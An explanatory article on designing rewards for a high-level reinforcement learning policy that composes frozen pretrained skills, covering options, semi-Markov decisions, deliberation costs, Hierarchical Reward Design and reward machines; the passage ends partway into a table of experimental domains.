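# Reward specification for a high-level policy that composes pretrained skills

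## Skills, options and the policy that chooses among them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent's behaviour into levels. The lower level consists of skills, such as opening a door or walking to the next room, each made up of many small movements. The upper level is a high-level policy, which picks a skill, lets it run and then picks another. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, compare this with planning a journey, in which a traveller decides whether to fly or drive long before working out the finger movements needed to phone for a taxi.

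Pretrained skills are appealing largely because an agent can reuse them. An agent that already has suitable skills can handle a new task by learning only a high-level policy, which usually takes far less learning than mastering every low-level movement from scratch.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

The standard mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each discrete time step, the agent observes a state and takes an action. For a household robot, the state might include its position, its battery level and where the cups are. Researchers call the lowest-level actions, such as a command to one motor, primitive actions. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

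A policy is a rule for acting: for every state, it gives the probability of each available action. Comparing two policies takes a single number for each course of events, and that number is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly rewards lose weight with delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 contributes 1 to the return if it arrives on the first step, about 0.39 on the tenth and less than 0.01 on the fiftieth. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, and an optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state.

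In this model, the reward specifies the task. For the robot, a task reward might be 1 when a dirty cup lands in the sink and 0 at all other times. The learning algorithm has no other information about what counts as success, so if the designer also wants the floor to stay dry, the reward needs a term for that.

### Options and the call-and-return loop

"Skill" is an old and rather loose word. The most widely used way of making it exact is the option, which Sutton and colleagues define as a triple:

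- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- an internal policy, which chooses primitive actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

Their example of an option for opening doors has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, a termination condition that is met when the door is open, and an initiation set limited to states in which a door is present. Another of their examples is a robot that docks with its battery charger. The designer might write the docking policy only for states in which the charger is in sight, and have the option stop when the robot either docks or loses sight of the charger. An option's termination therefore does not prove that it succeeded.

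The definition is deliberately broad. A primitive action is an option that always lasts one step. An option may also time out, in which case its stopping rule depends on how long it has been running as well as on the state. In practice, many designers simplify. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that methods often let every skill start in any state and stop after a fixed number of steps.

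The usual way to run a set of options is the call-and-return loop. Suppose the household robot is standing in the hallway and has to bring a cup to the sink. The high-level policy takes in the current state and rules out any skill whose initiation set doesn't include that state. Grasping, for example, is unavailable because no cup is within reach. The high-level policy picks "go to the kitchen", and that skill's internal policy issues the motor commands while the high-level policy does nothing. After every step, the termination condition determines whether the skill continues. Perhaps forty steps later, the robot reaches the kitchen table, the skill stops, and the high-level policy picks again based on the new state. It picks "grasp the cup", then "go to the sink", then "let go", making each choice when the previous skill ends. The loop runs until the task is over.

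Under this arrangement, the agent can't reconsider until a skill ends. If someone moves the cup while the robot is on its way, the robot still walks to the old spot. Sutton and colleagues proposed comparing, at each step, the expected return from continuing with the expected return from stopping and choosing again, and switching when the latter is higher. They proved that, for a fixed set of options and accurate values, this never does worse than waiting. Call-and-return is still the most common scheme, and it uses less computation. Choosing a skill may require a long computation, such as a passage of written reasoning from a language model, and the loop does this only when a skill ends.

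A small experiment by Sutton and colleagues shows how options can speed up planning. The agent lives on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, and each of its four primitive actions, which are single-cell movements, sends it in the wrong direction a third of the time. The experiment added eight options, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits. With the goal in a hallway, state values were computed by value iteration, a planning method that spreads information outwards from the goal in rounds. Two rounds with the hallway options gave every cell an accurate value, while two rounds with primitive actions left most cells at their starting value of zero.

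Then they moved the goal to the middle of a room. No hallway option stops there, so planning with those options alone could never completely solve the task, and an agent learning with them reached the goal only when a random misstep happened to land on it. Adding the primitive actions back to the choices fixed this. When a high-level policy can choose only from a given set of skills, those skills limit how well it can perform. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a jammed door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. An agent that has only a rigid door-opening skill can't get through, however well its high-level policy chooses.

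### Decisions of unequal length

Choosing a skill is much like choosing an action in an MDP, except that one skill may run for three time steps and the next for forty. Actions in an ordinary MDP all last one step, so modeling skills requires a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), in which an action takes a variable and possibly random amount of time.

Sutton and colleagues prove that any MDP with a fixed set of options, each of which runs until it terminates, forms an SMDP. The options serve as the SMDP's actions. For each state and option, an SMDP also needs the expected discounted reward while the option runs (the option-level reward) and the joint probabilities of where the option will end and how long it will take. These depend only on the option and the state in which it began, so they are well defined. The standard planning and learning algorithms, with their convergence guarantees,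 therefore carry over to the choice of skills.

A skill's duration affects its value because discounting is applied per time step, not per decision. If a skill runs for k steps, the value of the state where it ends is multiplied by γᵏ. Suppose two skills bring the robot to the same kitchen door with no reward on the way, one in 3 steps and the other in 12, and the value from the door onward is 1. At γ = 0.9, the fast skill is worth about 0.73 and the slow one about 0.28. A learner that discounted once per decision would value both at 0.9 and would not favor the fast one.

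Current systems handle this the same way. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), agents learn skills by playing games against one another. The high-level policy discounts by γᵏ between successive choices of skill, while the low-level policy discounts by γ at every step. If all skills last the same number of steps, γᵏ is constant and the SMDP reduces to an ordinary MDP with a steeper discount.

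In a hierarchy, the agent's next low-level action depends on which skill is running as well as on the state, so an observer who knew only the state could not predict it. Sutton and colleagues point out that a skill for picking up an object and a skill for putting it down may call for different arm movements in the same position.

### Where skills come from, and what it means to freeze them

Designers can build skills in several ways before they know what the tasks will be. They can write them by hand, such as robot controllers that move a joint to a given angle or pick up an object. They can also train skills to imitate recorded behaviour. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) describes the common method, behaviour cloning, in which the low-level policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Unsupervised skill discovery uses neither demonstrations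 nor task rewards, and looks for skills that differ from one another. Designers can also describe each skill in words and train it with a reward based on a language model's judgements, as Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues did for the computer game NetHack in *MaestroMotif* (2024).

DIAYN (short for "Diversity is All You Need") is a well-known method for unsupervised skill discovery. The agent draws a skill label z at random and acts on it, and a classifier q tries to guess the label from the states the agent visits. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) gives the skill's reward as log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With eight equally likely skills, the reward is about 2.1 in a state where the classifier is certain of the right label, and 0 where it does no better than chance. Training therefore pushes the skills towards states that distinguish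 them from one another. The reward doesn't depend on whether the skills are useful or easy to combine. DADS, a successor that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents alongside DIAYN, also requires a skill's effects to be predictable.

Once the skills exist, the designer can freeze them so that they don't change while the high-level policy learns or operates. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) reports a typical experiment. The researchers froze the low-level policy, gave the agent a new task with sparse (infrequent) rewards, and trained a high-level controller that chose a skill at fixed intervals.

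The main argument for freezing the skills is stability. If the skills keep changing, the high-level policy's past experience goes out of date. For example, a stored record that "skill 3, started in the hallway, ended in the kitchen" becomes misleading once further training has altered skill 3. If the skills are fixed, the same choice in the same state leads to the same distribution of outcomes throughout training.

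Any defects in the skills also remain. In the bisimulation experiments, a rival method called OPAL learned skills by behaviour cloning. In a maze environment, it performed well when its training data consisted of purposeful movement but failed completely when the data came from low-quality exploration. Training the high-level policy could not make up for the skills' defects.

Some systems do not separate the two phases. The self-play system trains both levels together, on the reasoning that better strategies expose the agent to situations that call for new skills, and that more skills make better strategies possible. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) likewise presents an agent, Wayfarer, that learns its options from experience shaped by its choices in pursuit of a task. Joint training of this kind needs a task from the start, whereas a library of frozen skills can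 be built before a task is chosen.

### From comparisons to numbers

Reinforcement learning needs a reward in the form of a number, but people and language models often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either of them. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. It assumes that each item has a hidden score and that the odds of preferring one item to another depend on the gap between their scores. The items may be single observations, whole trajectories (records of the states and actions in a stretch of behaviour) or written plans. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores, which serve here as rewards, then

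P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and differences of 1, 2 and 4 give about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98 respectively. Conversely, an annotator (the person or language model making the comparisons) who picks a over b in 88 of 100 comparisons is behaving as if a were worth 2 more than b. Fitting a function to many such choices produces a reward model, which can score items that nobody has compared.

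The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale. This is harmless when ranking two observations, but it may not be for an agent that adds up rewards over time, because a constant bonus at every step favours behaviour that prolongs the episode.

### A new task arrives

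The household robot has frozen skills for walking, grasping, opening doors and docking. Its owner might ask it to clear the table before guests arrive, a task nobody had in mind when the skills were trained. The owner probably also has wishes that the request leaves out, such as clearing certain things first or not carrying glasses past the sleeping dog. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* that research on hierarchical agents has mostly taken rewards as given and paid little attention to how to design them. The skills already determine how the robot moves, but an engineer, the owner or a language model acting on the owner's words still has to specify what the high-level policy should maximise.

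## The task return as the high-level objective

The standard objective for the high-level policy is to maximise the expected discounted sum of task rewards, just as it would be for an agent without skills. Each skill gets credit for the task reward received while it runs and for the value of the state in which it leaves the agent.

### Crediting a skill with what happens while it runs

Suppose skill o starts in state s and stops after k steps. Its option-level reward is

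R(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ],

where r₁ to rₖ are the task rewards at those steps and E is the average over everything left to chance, including k itself. The value of choosing o in s, written Q(s, o), adds what the agent can expect afterwards:

Q(s, o) = R(s, o) + E[γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)].

Here s′ is the state in which the skill stops, and the maximum runs over the skills o′ that can start there. This is the Bellman equation over skills, which expresses the value of choosing a skill in terms of the values of the choices that follow it. To evaluate a high-level policy that isn't optimal, one replaces the maximum with the average over the skills the policy would pick.

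Unrolling the equation gives the same objective as a flat agent's. If the first skill lasts four steps and the second three, the second skill's option-level reward is multiplied by γ⁴ in the total. Each of the second skill's rewards therefore has the same weight as in a single seven-step sequence, and the total is r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁶r₇. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) states the same identity using two models for each option, one for the reward it collects and one for where it ends.

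A skill can lose reward while it runs and still be the right choice. Dietterich (2000) gives an example with a taxi in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. Every action has a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger adds 20. Reaching the passenger and picking them up takes two actions, and driving to the destination and setting them down takes eight. Without discounting, the skill "get the passenger" has an option-level reward of −2 and the rest of the trip is worth 12, so choosing the skill is worth 10.

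### The short cut over the wet floor

Whoever implements this has to add up the rewards inside the skill, and it is easy to read the reward only when the skill stops. Suppose the household robot has two skills for bringing a cup to the sink. Skill A goes around the wet part of the floor and takes four steps, with task rewards of −1, −1, −1 and +10. Skill B cuts across it and takes three, with rewards of −1, −6 and +10. The task ends when either skill does, so there is no later value to add. At γ = 0.9,

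A: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58

B: −1 − 5.4 + 8.1 = 1.70

| | Skill A (around) | Skill B (across) |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated task reward | 4.58 | 1.70 |
| Reward read only at the end | 7.29 | 8.10 |

The accumulated reward favours A by a wide margin. If the agent counts only the final +10, discounted by the time taken to reach it, it prefers B because B is quicker. This calculation omits the −6 received partway through skill B.

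Reward sampled only at decision points misses what happens while a skill is running. Any scoring method that looks only at the states where skills start and stop has the same problem, whether a program, a person or a language model does the scoring. Such a method can still penalize damage that leaves a trace in the final state, such as wet tracks on kitchen tiles, but it can't detect a near miss with a sleeping dog, which leaves none. It is safer to log the task reward at every primitive step and give the high-level learner the discounted sum.

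When the task continues after a skill ends, the best choice also depends on the value of the state the skill leads to. If both skills led to the same state with further value V, A would be worth 4.58 + 0.656V and B 1.70 + 0.729V, since B gets there one step sooner. When V is above about 39.5, B is the better choice under this task reward, even though it crosses the wet floor. A designer who finds that unacceptable has to change the −6 in that reward.

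### Three meanings of "optimal"

A high-level policy that maximises the task return may still be far from the best behaviour possible. Researchers distinguish three standards:

- The best policy overall achieves the highest return of any policy over primitive actions.
- A hierarchically optimal policy achieves the highest return among the policies that the given hierarchy allows.
- A recursively optimal policy is one in which each skill is best for its own local reward, given the skills below it.

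Dietterich, whose MAXQ method aims for recursive optimality, gives an example in which the last two differ. A robot starts in the left of two rooms and must reach a goal in the right one, with a reward of -1 for each move. One skill leaves the left room and another goes to the goal. The rooms are joined by two doors, an upper one two moves from the goal and a lower one six moves away. The exit skill's local reward is the same for both doors, so the skill learns to take the nearer one. From some cells that is the lower door, and the robot saves a move or two in the first room but takes four extra moves in the second.

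In Dietterich's maze, the best policy within the hierarchy is also the best overall. A small change to the maze makes all three kinds of optimal policy differ. The robot starts two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one, and the wall has an added hatch three moves from the start and one from the goal. Climbing through the hatch requires a movement that neither skill is allowed to use.

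| Standard | Route | Moves | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall | Hatch | 3 + 1 | −4 |
| Hierarchically optimal | Upper door | 4 + 2 | −6 |
| Recursively optimal | Lower door | 2 + 6 | −8 |

Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because a skill trained without reference to what comes next can be reused in many tasks, which is also the appeal of a pretrained library. He notes that giving the exit skill a local reward of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one would remove the loss, since these are the true values of standing there. But nobody knows these values until the larger task has been solved. An earlier method by Dean and Lin starts with estimates, solves the whole problem, corrects the estimates and repeats, which is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

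Another remedy is to give the skill the agent's destination as an input. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a hierarchically optimal policy as one that, given the destination, picks the exit that minimises total travelling time. In MAXQ, a designer can get this behaviour for selected skills by making the relevant facts, here the destination, parameters of the subtask.

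### The ceiling set by the library

Freezing the skills settles these questions before the task is specified. If the library holds a single "leave the room" skill that heads for the nearest door, the robot in the table gets −8 however well the high-level policy chooses. If it holds one skill for each door, a high-level policy trained on the task return picks the upper door and gets −6. The hierarchically optimal policy therefore depends on how finely the library divides behaviour. Dietterich points out that fixed options are the most restrictive case, because the agent can only string together complete policies that someone else has written.

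This splits any shortfall into two parts. Suppose the library has both door skills, but a half-trained high-level policy still uses the lower door and scores four points less than the best overall policy. Two of those points are lost through its poor choice of door, and more training can recover them. The other two are lost because the library has no hatch skill, and no high-level reward can recover them. An engineer who sees a disappointing return should therefore find out which part caused it before rewriting the reward.

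Letting the high-level policy choose primitive actions as well as skills, as Sutton and colleagues did in the four-room grid, in principle removes the ceiling on performance. But Dietterich notes that once the primitive actions are available, it is hard to prove anything about how much the options speed up learning, and they may even slow it down. Klissarov and colleagues describe the usual tradeoff as giving up some performance to learn from less experience. *Multiscale Markov Decision Problems* (2012) instead keeps the best overall policy as its standard and presents hierarchical algorithms that converge to it.

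### Charging the agent for changing skills

Some designers depart from the task return on purpose. The most common departure is a deliberation cost, a small charge each time a skill stops and the agent has to choose again. Harb and colleagues justify it by bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that a sensible standard for decisions must allow for limits on the time and computation available. Running a skill is cheap in their model and choosing one is expensive. The objective becomes

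expected task return − η × expected discounted number of stops,

where η is the price of one stop. At η = 0 this is the plain task return again.

The charge favours long skills because they spread it over more steps. If a skill continues after each step with probability κ, its average charge per step is (1 − γκ)η. At γ = 0.9, this is η for a skill that always stops after one step and 0.19η for one that continues with probability 0.9. When the agent is also learning when to stop, switching is worthwhile only if the expected improvement exceeds η.

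A penalty on each choice of skill can make the agent give up task reward. Suppose one long skill earns 5.0 and two shorter skills in succession earn 5.3, ignoring discounting. With a penalty of 0.5 per choice, the totals are 4.5 and 4.3, so the agent takes the long skill and forgoes 0.3 of task reward. That is right if each choice really uses resources worth 0.5, as it might when a language model does the choosing. But if someone picked the 0.5 because the resulting behaviour looked tidier, the penalty is an error in the objective.

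Harb and colleagues tested the idea on Atari games with agents that were still learning their skills. Without a switching penalty, the skills soon shrank to single steps. With one, the skills in the maze game Amidar lasted much longer and ended mainly at intersections, where the agent had a decision to make. Game scores often rose as well. In Hero, a penalty of 0.02 that counted only at the moment of switching gave 20,100 points, against 2,625 with no penalty. But a penalty of 0.005 that also took future switches into account gave 0 points in Hero and lowered the Amidar score from 512 to 323. The effect of a given η also depends on the size of the game's rewards, so a value that suits one task may be negligible or far too large in another. Part of the benefit probably came from keeping the skills from collapsing while they were being learned, and frozen skills with fixed stopping rules cannot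 collapse.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) shows that long-lasting skills are not valuable in themselves. It compared several penalties for switching skills in a four-room grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. With a penalty that shrinks the longer a skill has run, skills lasted 27 steps on average and the agent earned a discounted return of 0.62. With no penalty, skills lasted 1.5 steps and the return was 0.79. The paper's own method did best, with 3-step skills and a return of 0.84. It sets the penalty equal to the gap in value between the current skill and the best alternative, so the penalty disappears as soon as another skill becomes at least as good.

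Ammoura and colleagues could not have the agent learn the charge by maximising its return, because a charge can only lower the return and the learned charge would fall to zero. They instead trained the charge separately, towards the value gap. The method also did better after they moved the goal in a pinball game, succeeding in 52% of the first ten episodes against 18% with a fixed charge, though results varied widely across the ten runs of each. Both test environments are simple navigation tasks, and the paper leaves open whether the coupled updates always converge.

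### One reward for the manager, another for the worker

The designs discussed so far judge both levels on the basis of the task reward. Feudal designs, named after Dayan and Hinton's feudal reinforcement learning of the early 1990s, reward the two levels differently. A manager picks a subgoal, such as "be at the kitchen door", and a worker tries to reach it. According to Qian and colleagues, the manager receives the task reward, as a high-level policy over options does, while the worker receives a separate pseudo-reward for progress towards its current subgoal. The worker therefore gets frequent feedback and does not have to learn the overall task.

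This works only if the two rewards are kept separate. If the manager counted the worker's pseudo-rewards as its own, its values would be what Dietterich calls "contaminated", and it would favour subgoals whose pseudo-rewards are easy to earn. MAXQ guards against this by learning two value estimates for each subtask. The subtask chooses its own actions using the estimate that includes the pseudo-reward, while the level above uses the one that includes only real task reward.

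Separating the rewards does not fix a badly specified worker. Dietterich gives an example in which the robot in his maze can also move west and, by analogy with the left-hand room, the skill for the right-hand room ends successfully either at the goal or on leaving the room. From most cells a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the left room, the exit skill sends it into the right room again, and it loops forever. A manager with only these two skills cannot break the loop. A manager can also waste time by setting subgoals that its worker cannot reach.

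When the library is frozen, the worker's reward shapes the skills only before the new task begins. Skill B might well have been trained on a pseudo-reward for reaching the sink quickly, with no penalty for crossing wet floors. The manager's accumulated task reward is then the only remaining check, and it helps only if the library also contains skill A.

### An early test with language-conditioned skills

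In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) built a system of this kind in which the subgoals are sentences. The agent pushes up to five coloured objects around a simulated surface. They first trained a low-level policy to follow instructions about how the objects should lie relative to one another, rewarding it when a program confirmed that the arrangement matched the instruction. Then they trained a high-level policy to choose among 80 such instructions, each of which ran for five low-level steps. The high-level policy learned only from the task reward, which was −10 while any requirement was unmet and 0 once all of them were met. One task had ten requirements, such as the red ball being to the right of the purple one.

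The system solved all three of the main tasks, using the same low-level policy for each. A flat agent solved two when it received the objects' positions directly, but made no progress on any when it had to work from images. Two other hierarchical methods, HIRO and Option-Critic, learned nothing useful. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Their system had language supervision during pretraining, while Option-Critic had to discover its skills from the sparse task reward. They also had to adapt HIRO to a larger goal space than that of its original navigation tasks, and they ran only three random seeds per condition. Still, the experiment shows that a plain task reward can be enough for the high-level policy when the skills are good and cover what the task needs.

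In this training procedure, the high-level reward depends only on the state at the end of the five steps. This does little harm in ball sorting, where only the final arrangement matters and pushing a ball the wrong way just wastes time. But if the same agent were handling a fragile object, the reward would not reflect a collision in step three that left the final positions unchanged.

### What the task return offers, and what it needs

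The best argument for this objective is that it adds no new proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for what the designer wants. The task reward may already be a proxy with its own errors. Each additional reward, whether for switching less, making progress or choosing a sensible-looking skill, can introduce another error, and the high-level policy will optimise that error along with the rest of the reward. Using the task return also makes comparisons fairer, because a flat agent, a hierarchical agent and two rival skill libraries can all be scored on the same scale.

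The high-level objective is only as good as the task reward it sums. If the designer had given the step onto the wet floor the same −1 reward as any other step, skill B's return would be −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, higher than skill A's 4.58, even with the rewards summed correctly. A reward on states and primitive actions may also be unable to express a preference about the order of the skills, which is why Qian and colleagues add a separately designed term to the option-level reward.

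Even a correct task reward can be too sparse to learn from. Suppose the reward is given only on completion, the library has ten skills, and the task requires one particular sequence of five. A high-level policy that starts out choosing at random will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts, and until it does, the reward gives it no information about which choices are better. Searching through hundreds of motor commands would be far harder, but 100,000 attempts may still be too many for a real robot. Designers often add smaller rewards for signs of progress, known as reward shaping, but this reintroduces the proxies that the task return was supposed to avoid.

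Many new tasks, such as the owner's request to clear the table, come without a reward, so the high-level policy has no return to maximise until someone supplies a reward.

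## Rewards for which skill is chosen and in what order

An owner who asks the household robot to clear the table may also care about the order in which it works. Suppose cups and plates go in different dishwasher racks, so she wants the robot to finish one type of item before starting the other. It can start with either type, but it should not alternate between them. This preference is about the sequence of skills, and a flat reward, which depends only on the state and the primitive action, may be unable to express it.

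### Two histories that end in the same state

Suppose the state records where the robot is, what it is holding and what is left on the table, but not what is already in the dishwasher. On Monday the table starts with three cups and two plates, and the robot puts away a cup. On Tuesday it starts with two cups and three plates, and the robot puts away a plate. On both days the robot ends up at the dishwasher with empty hands, and two cups and two plates remain in the same places on the table.

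The owner wants the robot to fetch a cup next on Monday and a plate next on Tuesday. Let C be the highest return the robot can still earn if it fetches a cup next, and P the highest if it fetches a plate. Under a flat reward, C and P are the same on both days, because the state and all possible futures are the same. Reliably choosing the cup on Monday requires C > P, and reliably choosing the plate on Tuesday requires P > C, so no flat reward makes the robot prefer the right item on both days. If C = P, both items are equally good under the reward, and the robot fetches the right one only by chance.

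A reward that also depends on the previous skill avoids this problem. It can add a bonus of 5 when the robot fetches the same type of item it has just put away, which favours the cup on Monday and the plate on Tuesday.

### Hierarchical Reward Design

Qian and colleagues formalise this kind of reward as Hierarchical Reward Design, or HRD. The designer supplies two functions:

- a low-level reward r_L(s, o, a), for taking primitive action a in state s while skill o is running;
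- a high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o), for starting skill o in state s when the previous skill was o⁻.

The first covers how the agent carries out a skill, and the second covers which skill it picks and when. In the version of the problem that starts from written instructions, the task reward already exists, and so does a pseudo-reward r_p for completing each skill's own subtask. The designer adds one new term at each level, here called d_L and d_H:

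r_L(s, o, a) = r_p(s, o, a) + d_L(s, o, a)

r_H(o⁻, s, o) = R(s, o) + d_H(o⁻, s, o)

R(s, o) is again the option-level reward. Separating the task reward from the preferences saves work, because the designer writes the task reward once and changes only d_L and d_H for each new preference.

Any flat preference reward fits this scheme, because the designer can use it unchanged as d_L and set d_H to its expected discounted sum over the skill's run. HRD can therefore express at least as much as a flat reward, and the appendix gives two short proofs meant to show that it can express more. The first generalises the Monday and Tuesday argument to cases where two different skills lead to the same state and the designer wants a different skill to follow each. The second concerns preferences that depend on the skill now running. In one experiment, a robot should stay at least 1.5 metres from a stool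 when fetching or putting down an egg, but need not when handling an apple. A robot walking past the stool with empty hands may be in the same state and make the same movement in either case, so a flat reward must penalise both or neither.

The added terms encourage certain choices but don't require them. In Rescue World, one of the test environments, the task reward is 30 for each delivery and −1 for each step, and a sample program for d_H adds a bonus of 5 for staying with the same type of supply. With no discounting, each bonus offsets the penalty for five steps. If following the preference would add more steps than the bonuses offset, the best policy ignores it. A larger bonus would fix that, but one large enough to rival the delivery reward could distort the task.

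With a library of frozen skills, d_L comes too late to change anything, and the designer has only d_H to work with.

### Putting the previous skill into the state

The first proof works only because the state leaves out what the robot has just done. If the designer adds a label for the last skill, the two days no longer end in the same state, and an ordinary reward on states and actions can differ between them. In HRD, Qian and colleagues define the high-level state as the previous skill together with the environment's state, to show that the high-level problem is a valid semi-Markov decision process. If the state also includes the skill now running and a marker for its first step, a flat reward can reproduce both terms, giving d_H once at the start of each skill and d_L at every step.

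The objection is correct and narrows the claim. Hierarchical rewards are strictly more expressive than flat ones for a given description of the state, but the extra expressiveness comes from the additional variables, not the hierarchy itself. *HIRL* (2016) had already added such variables to handle rewards for ordered subgoals, using one bit per subgoal to record whether the agent had reached it. These bits are enough when the order is fixed in advance, but not for the owner, because they would record that a cup and a plate had both gone into the dishwasher without recording which went last.

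The proof also holds only if both histories are possible. If the table always started with two cups and two plates, then one cup and two plates remaining would mean that the robot had put away a cup, and a flat reward could be given for fetching whichever type already had one missing. A flat reward can also impose a fixed order, by rewarding the robot for fetching cups while any remain and plates afterwards. A robot that followed this order from the start would never mix the two types, and would lose only the option of starting with the plates, which matters if the guests are still using their cups.

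HRD's remaining benefits are mostly practical. Designers often have to write rewards for a simulator or robot whose state someone else has defined, and with HRD they can express many preferences about order by adding only the previous skill to that state. With four skills, this makes the set of states at most five times larger, counting a dummy value for the start, while a record of the whole history would grow with every step. HRD may also make rewards easier to write, but testing that requires experiments rather than proofs.

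### Allowing either order

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) centers on the difference between imposing one order and allowing either. Flat rewards are Markov rewards, because they ignore everything before the current step. The paper defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, it proves that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can capture. To capture a set of acceptable policies, in the paper's main sense, a reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.

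Two of the paper's examples closely resemble preferences about skills. In one, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do, and the state is the agent's position. This is much like finishing one type of item first. In the other, the agent has two states and two actions and should use each action in exactly one state, which is much like alternating between types.

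The second example shows why such tasks fail. If the policy "action 1 in the first state, action 2 in the second" is optimal, then action 1 is a best choice in the first state and action 2 is a best choice in the second. If the opposite policy is also optimal, then both actions are best choices in both states. Using action 1 everywhere is therefore optimal too, even though the designer wanted to exclude that policy. The designer can easily write a reward that makes just one of the two acceptable policies optimal, by giving 1 for each action that the policy would take and 0 for any other.

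Abel and colleagues also measured how often the problem arises by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included sets that no Markov reward could express, and the share that one could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs the environment's exact transition probabilities, which nobody has for a real kitchen. The paper also proves that a task may be expressible in each of several environments separately but not by a single reward for all of them. Similarly, a flat reward can capture the owner's wish for a table with known contents, but no single flat reward can capture it for every table. *On the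 Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that the negative results are counterexamples and do not give general conditions for when a Markov reward is enough.

Abel and colleagues say they study only Markov rewards partly because rewards on entire histories are hard to learn from, since the number of possible histories grows rapidly with length. A designer whose reward needs some history must therefore decide how much to keep.

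### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps the relevant part of the history in a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. At each step, a labelling function outputs the events that have occurred, such as "picked up coffee". These events move the machine between states, and its state determines the agent's reward.

In Toro Icarte and colleagues' main example, a robot must take coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot gets the coffee. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in u₁, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If it steps on a decoration in either state, the episode ends with a reward of 0. Reaching the office before getting the coffee also gives 0, so the same square can give different rewards, and the reward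 is not Markov in the environment's state alone. They show that it becomes Markov once the policy also receives the machine's state as input. Adding the previous skill to the input serves the same purpose, but with a reward machine the designer chooses what to remember.

HRD's memory amounts to a machine with one state per skill, and every new skill overwrites it. Suppose the household robot puts away a cup and then has to recharge. The previous skill is now "dock", so the high-level reward can't depend on whether the robot last handled a cup or a plate. A reward machine with the states "nothing yet", "cup last" and "plate last" would stay in "cup last" during docking. None of Qian and colleagues' environments includes such an interruption.

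Reward machines can distinguish histories by any pattern that a regular expression can describe, meaning any pattern built from sequences, alternatives and repetition. But they can't count without limit, so they can't make the reward depend on exactly how many times the agent has visited a place when that number has no upper bound.

Qian and colleagues object that work on reward machines has focused on faster learning and has left open how easily people can specify one. Language models have since taken over part of the specification. In *ARM-FM* (2025), foundation models turn a description of the task into a reward machine. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a language model writes both the list of events and the machines, and a vision-language model then marks the time steps at which each event holds. *RM-VLM* treats these marks as noisy because the vision model makes mistakes. If it missed "cup put away",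 the machine would be in the wrong state and later rewards would also be wrong. HRD doesn't need to detect which skill has run, because the agent chose it. But a skill can stop without succeeding, so the cup may still be on the table after the agent runs "put away a cup".

### From written instructions to reward programs

Qian and colleagues also present an algorithm, Language to Hierarchical Rewards (L2HR), in which a language model writes d_L and d_H as short programs. The prompt describes the task and the rough size of its reward, but withholds the task reward's code. It also contains excerpts of the environment's code, a list of the skills and actions, the preference in plain English, and some coding rules, such as not storing information between calls. L2HR then works as follows:

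1. The language model writes eight candidate programs for d_L.
2. L2HR discards any that do not compile or that refer to variables outside the permitted ones.
3. It trains a set of skills with each remaining program, and keeps the sets whose total pseudo-reward passes a threshold for completing subtasks.
4. The language model writes eight candidates for d_H, and L2HR checks them in the same way.
5. L2HR trains a high-level policy with each valid candidate, on top of one of the sets of skills it kept. It returns the policies, with their rewards, whose total task reward passes a second threshold.

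The skills do not change during the fifth step, so this part of the procedure applies directly to a frozen library.

Both thresholds test competence, not whether the agent follows the preference. A program that compiles and does nothing would pass. One such program, a sample flat program for Rescue World, sets the type of the last delivery to −1, with a comment that the value is to be inferred from context. No supply has type −1, so the program never gives its bonus for staying with the same type.

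### Tests in three simulated domains

The experiments used three environments, each with a preference about the order of the skills.

| Domain | Task | Preference about order | Preference about execution |
|---|---|---|---|
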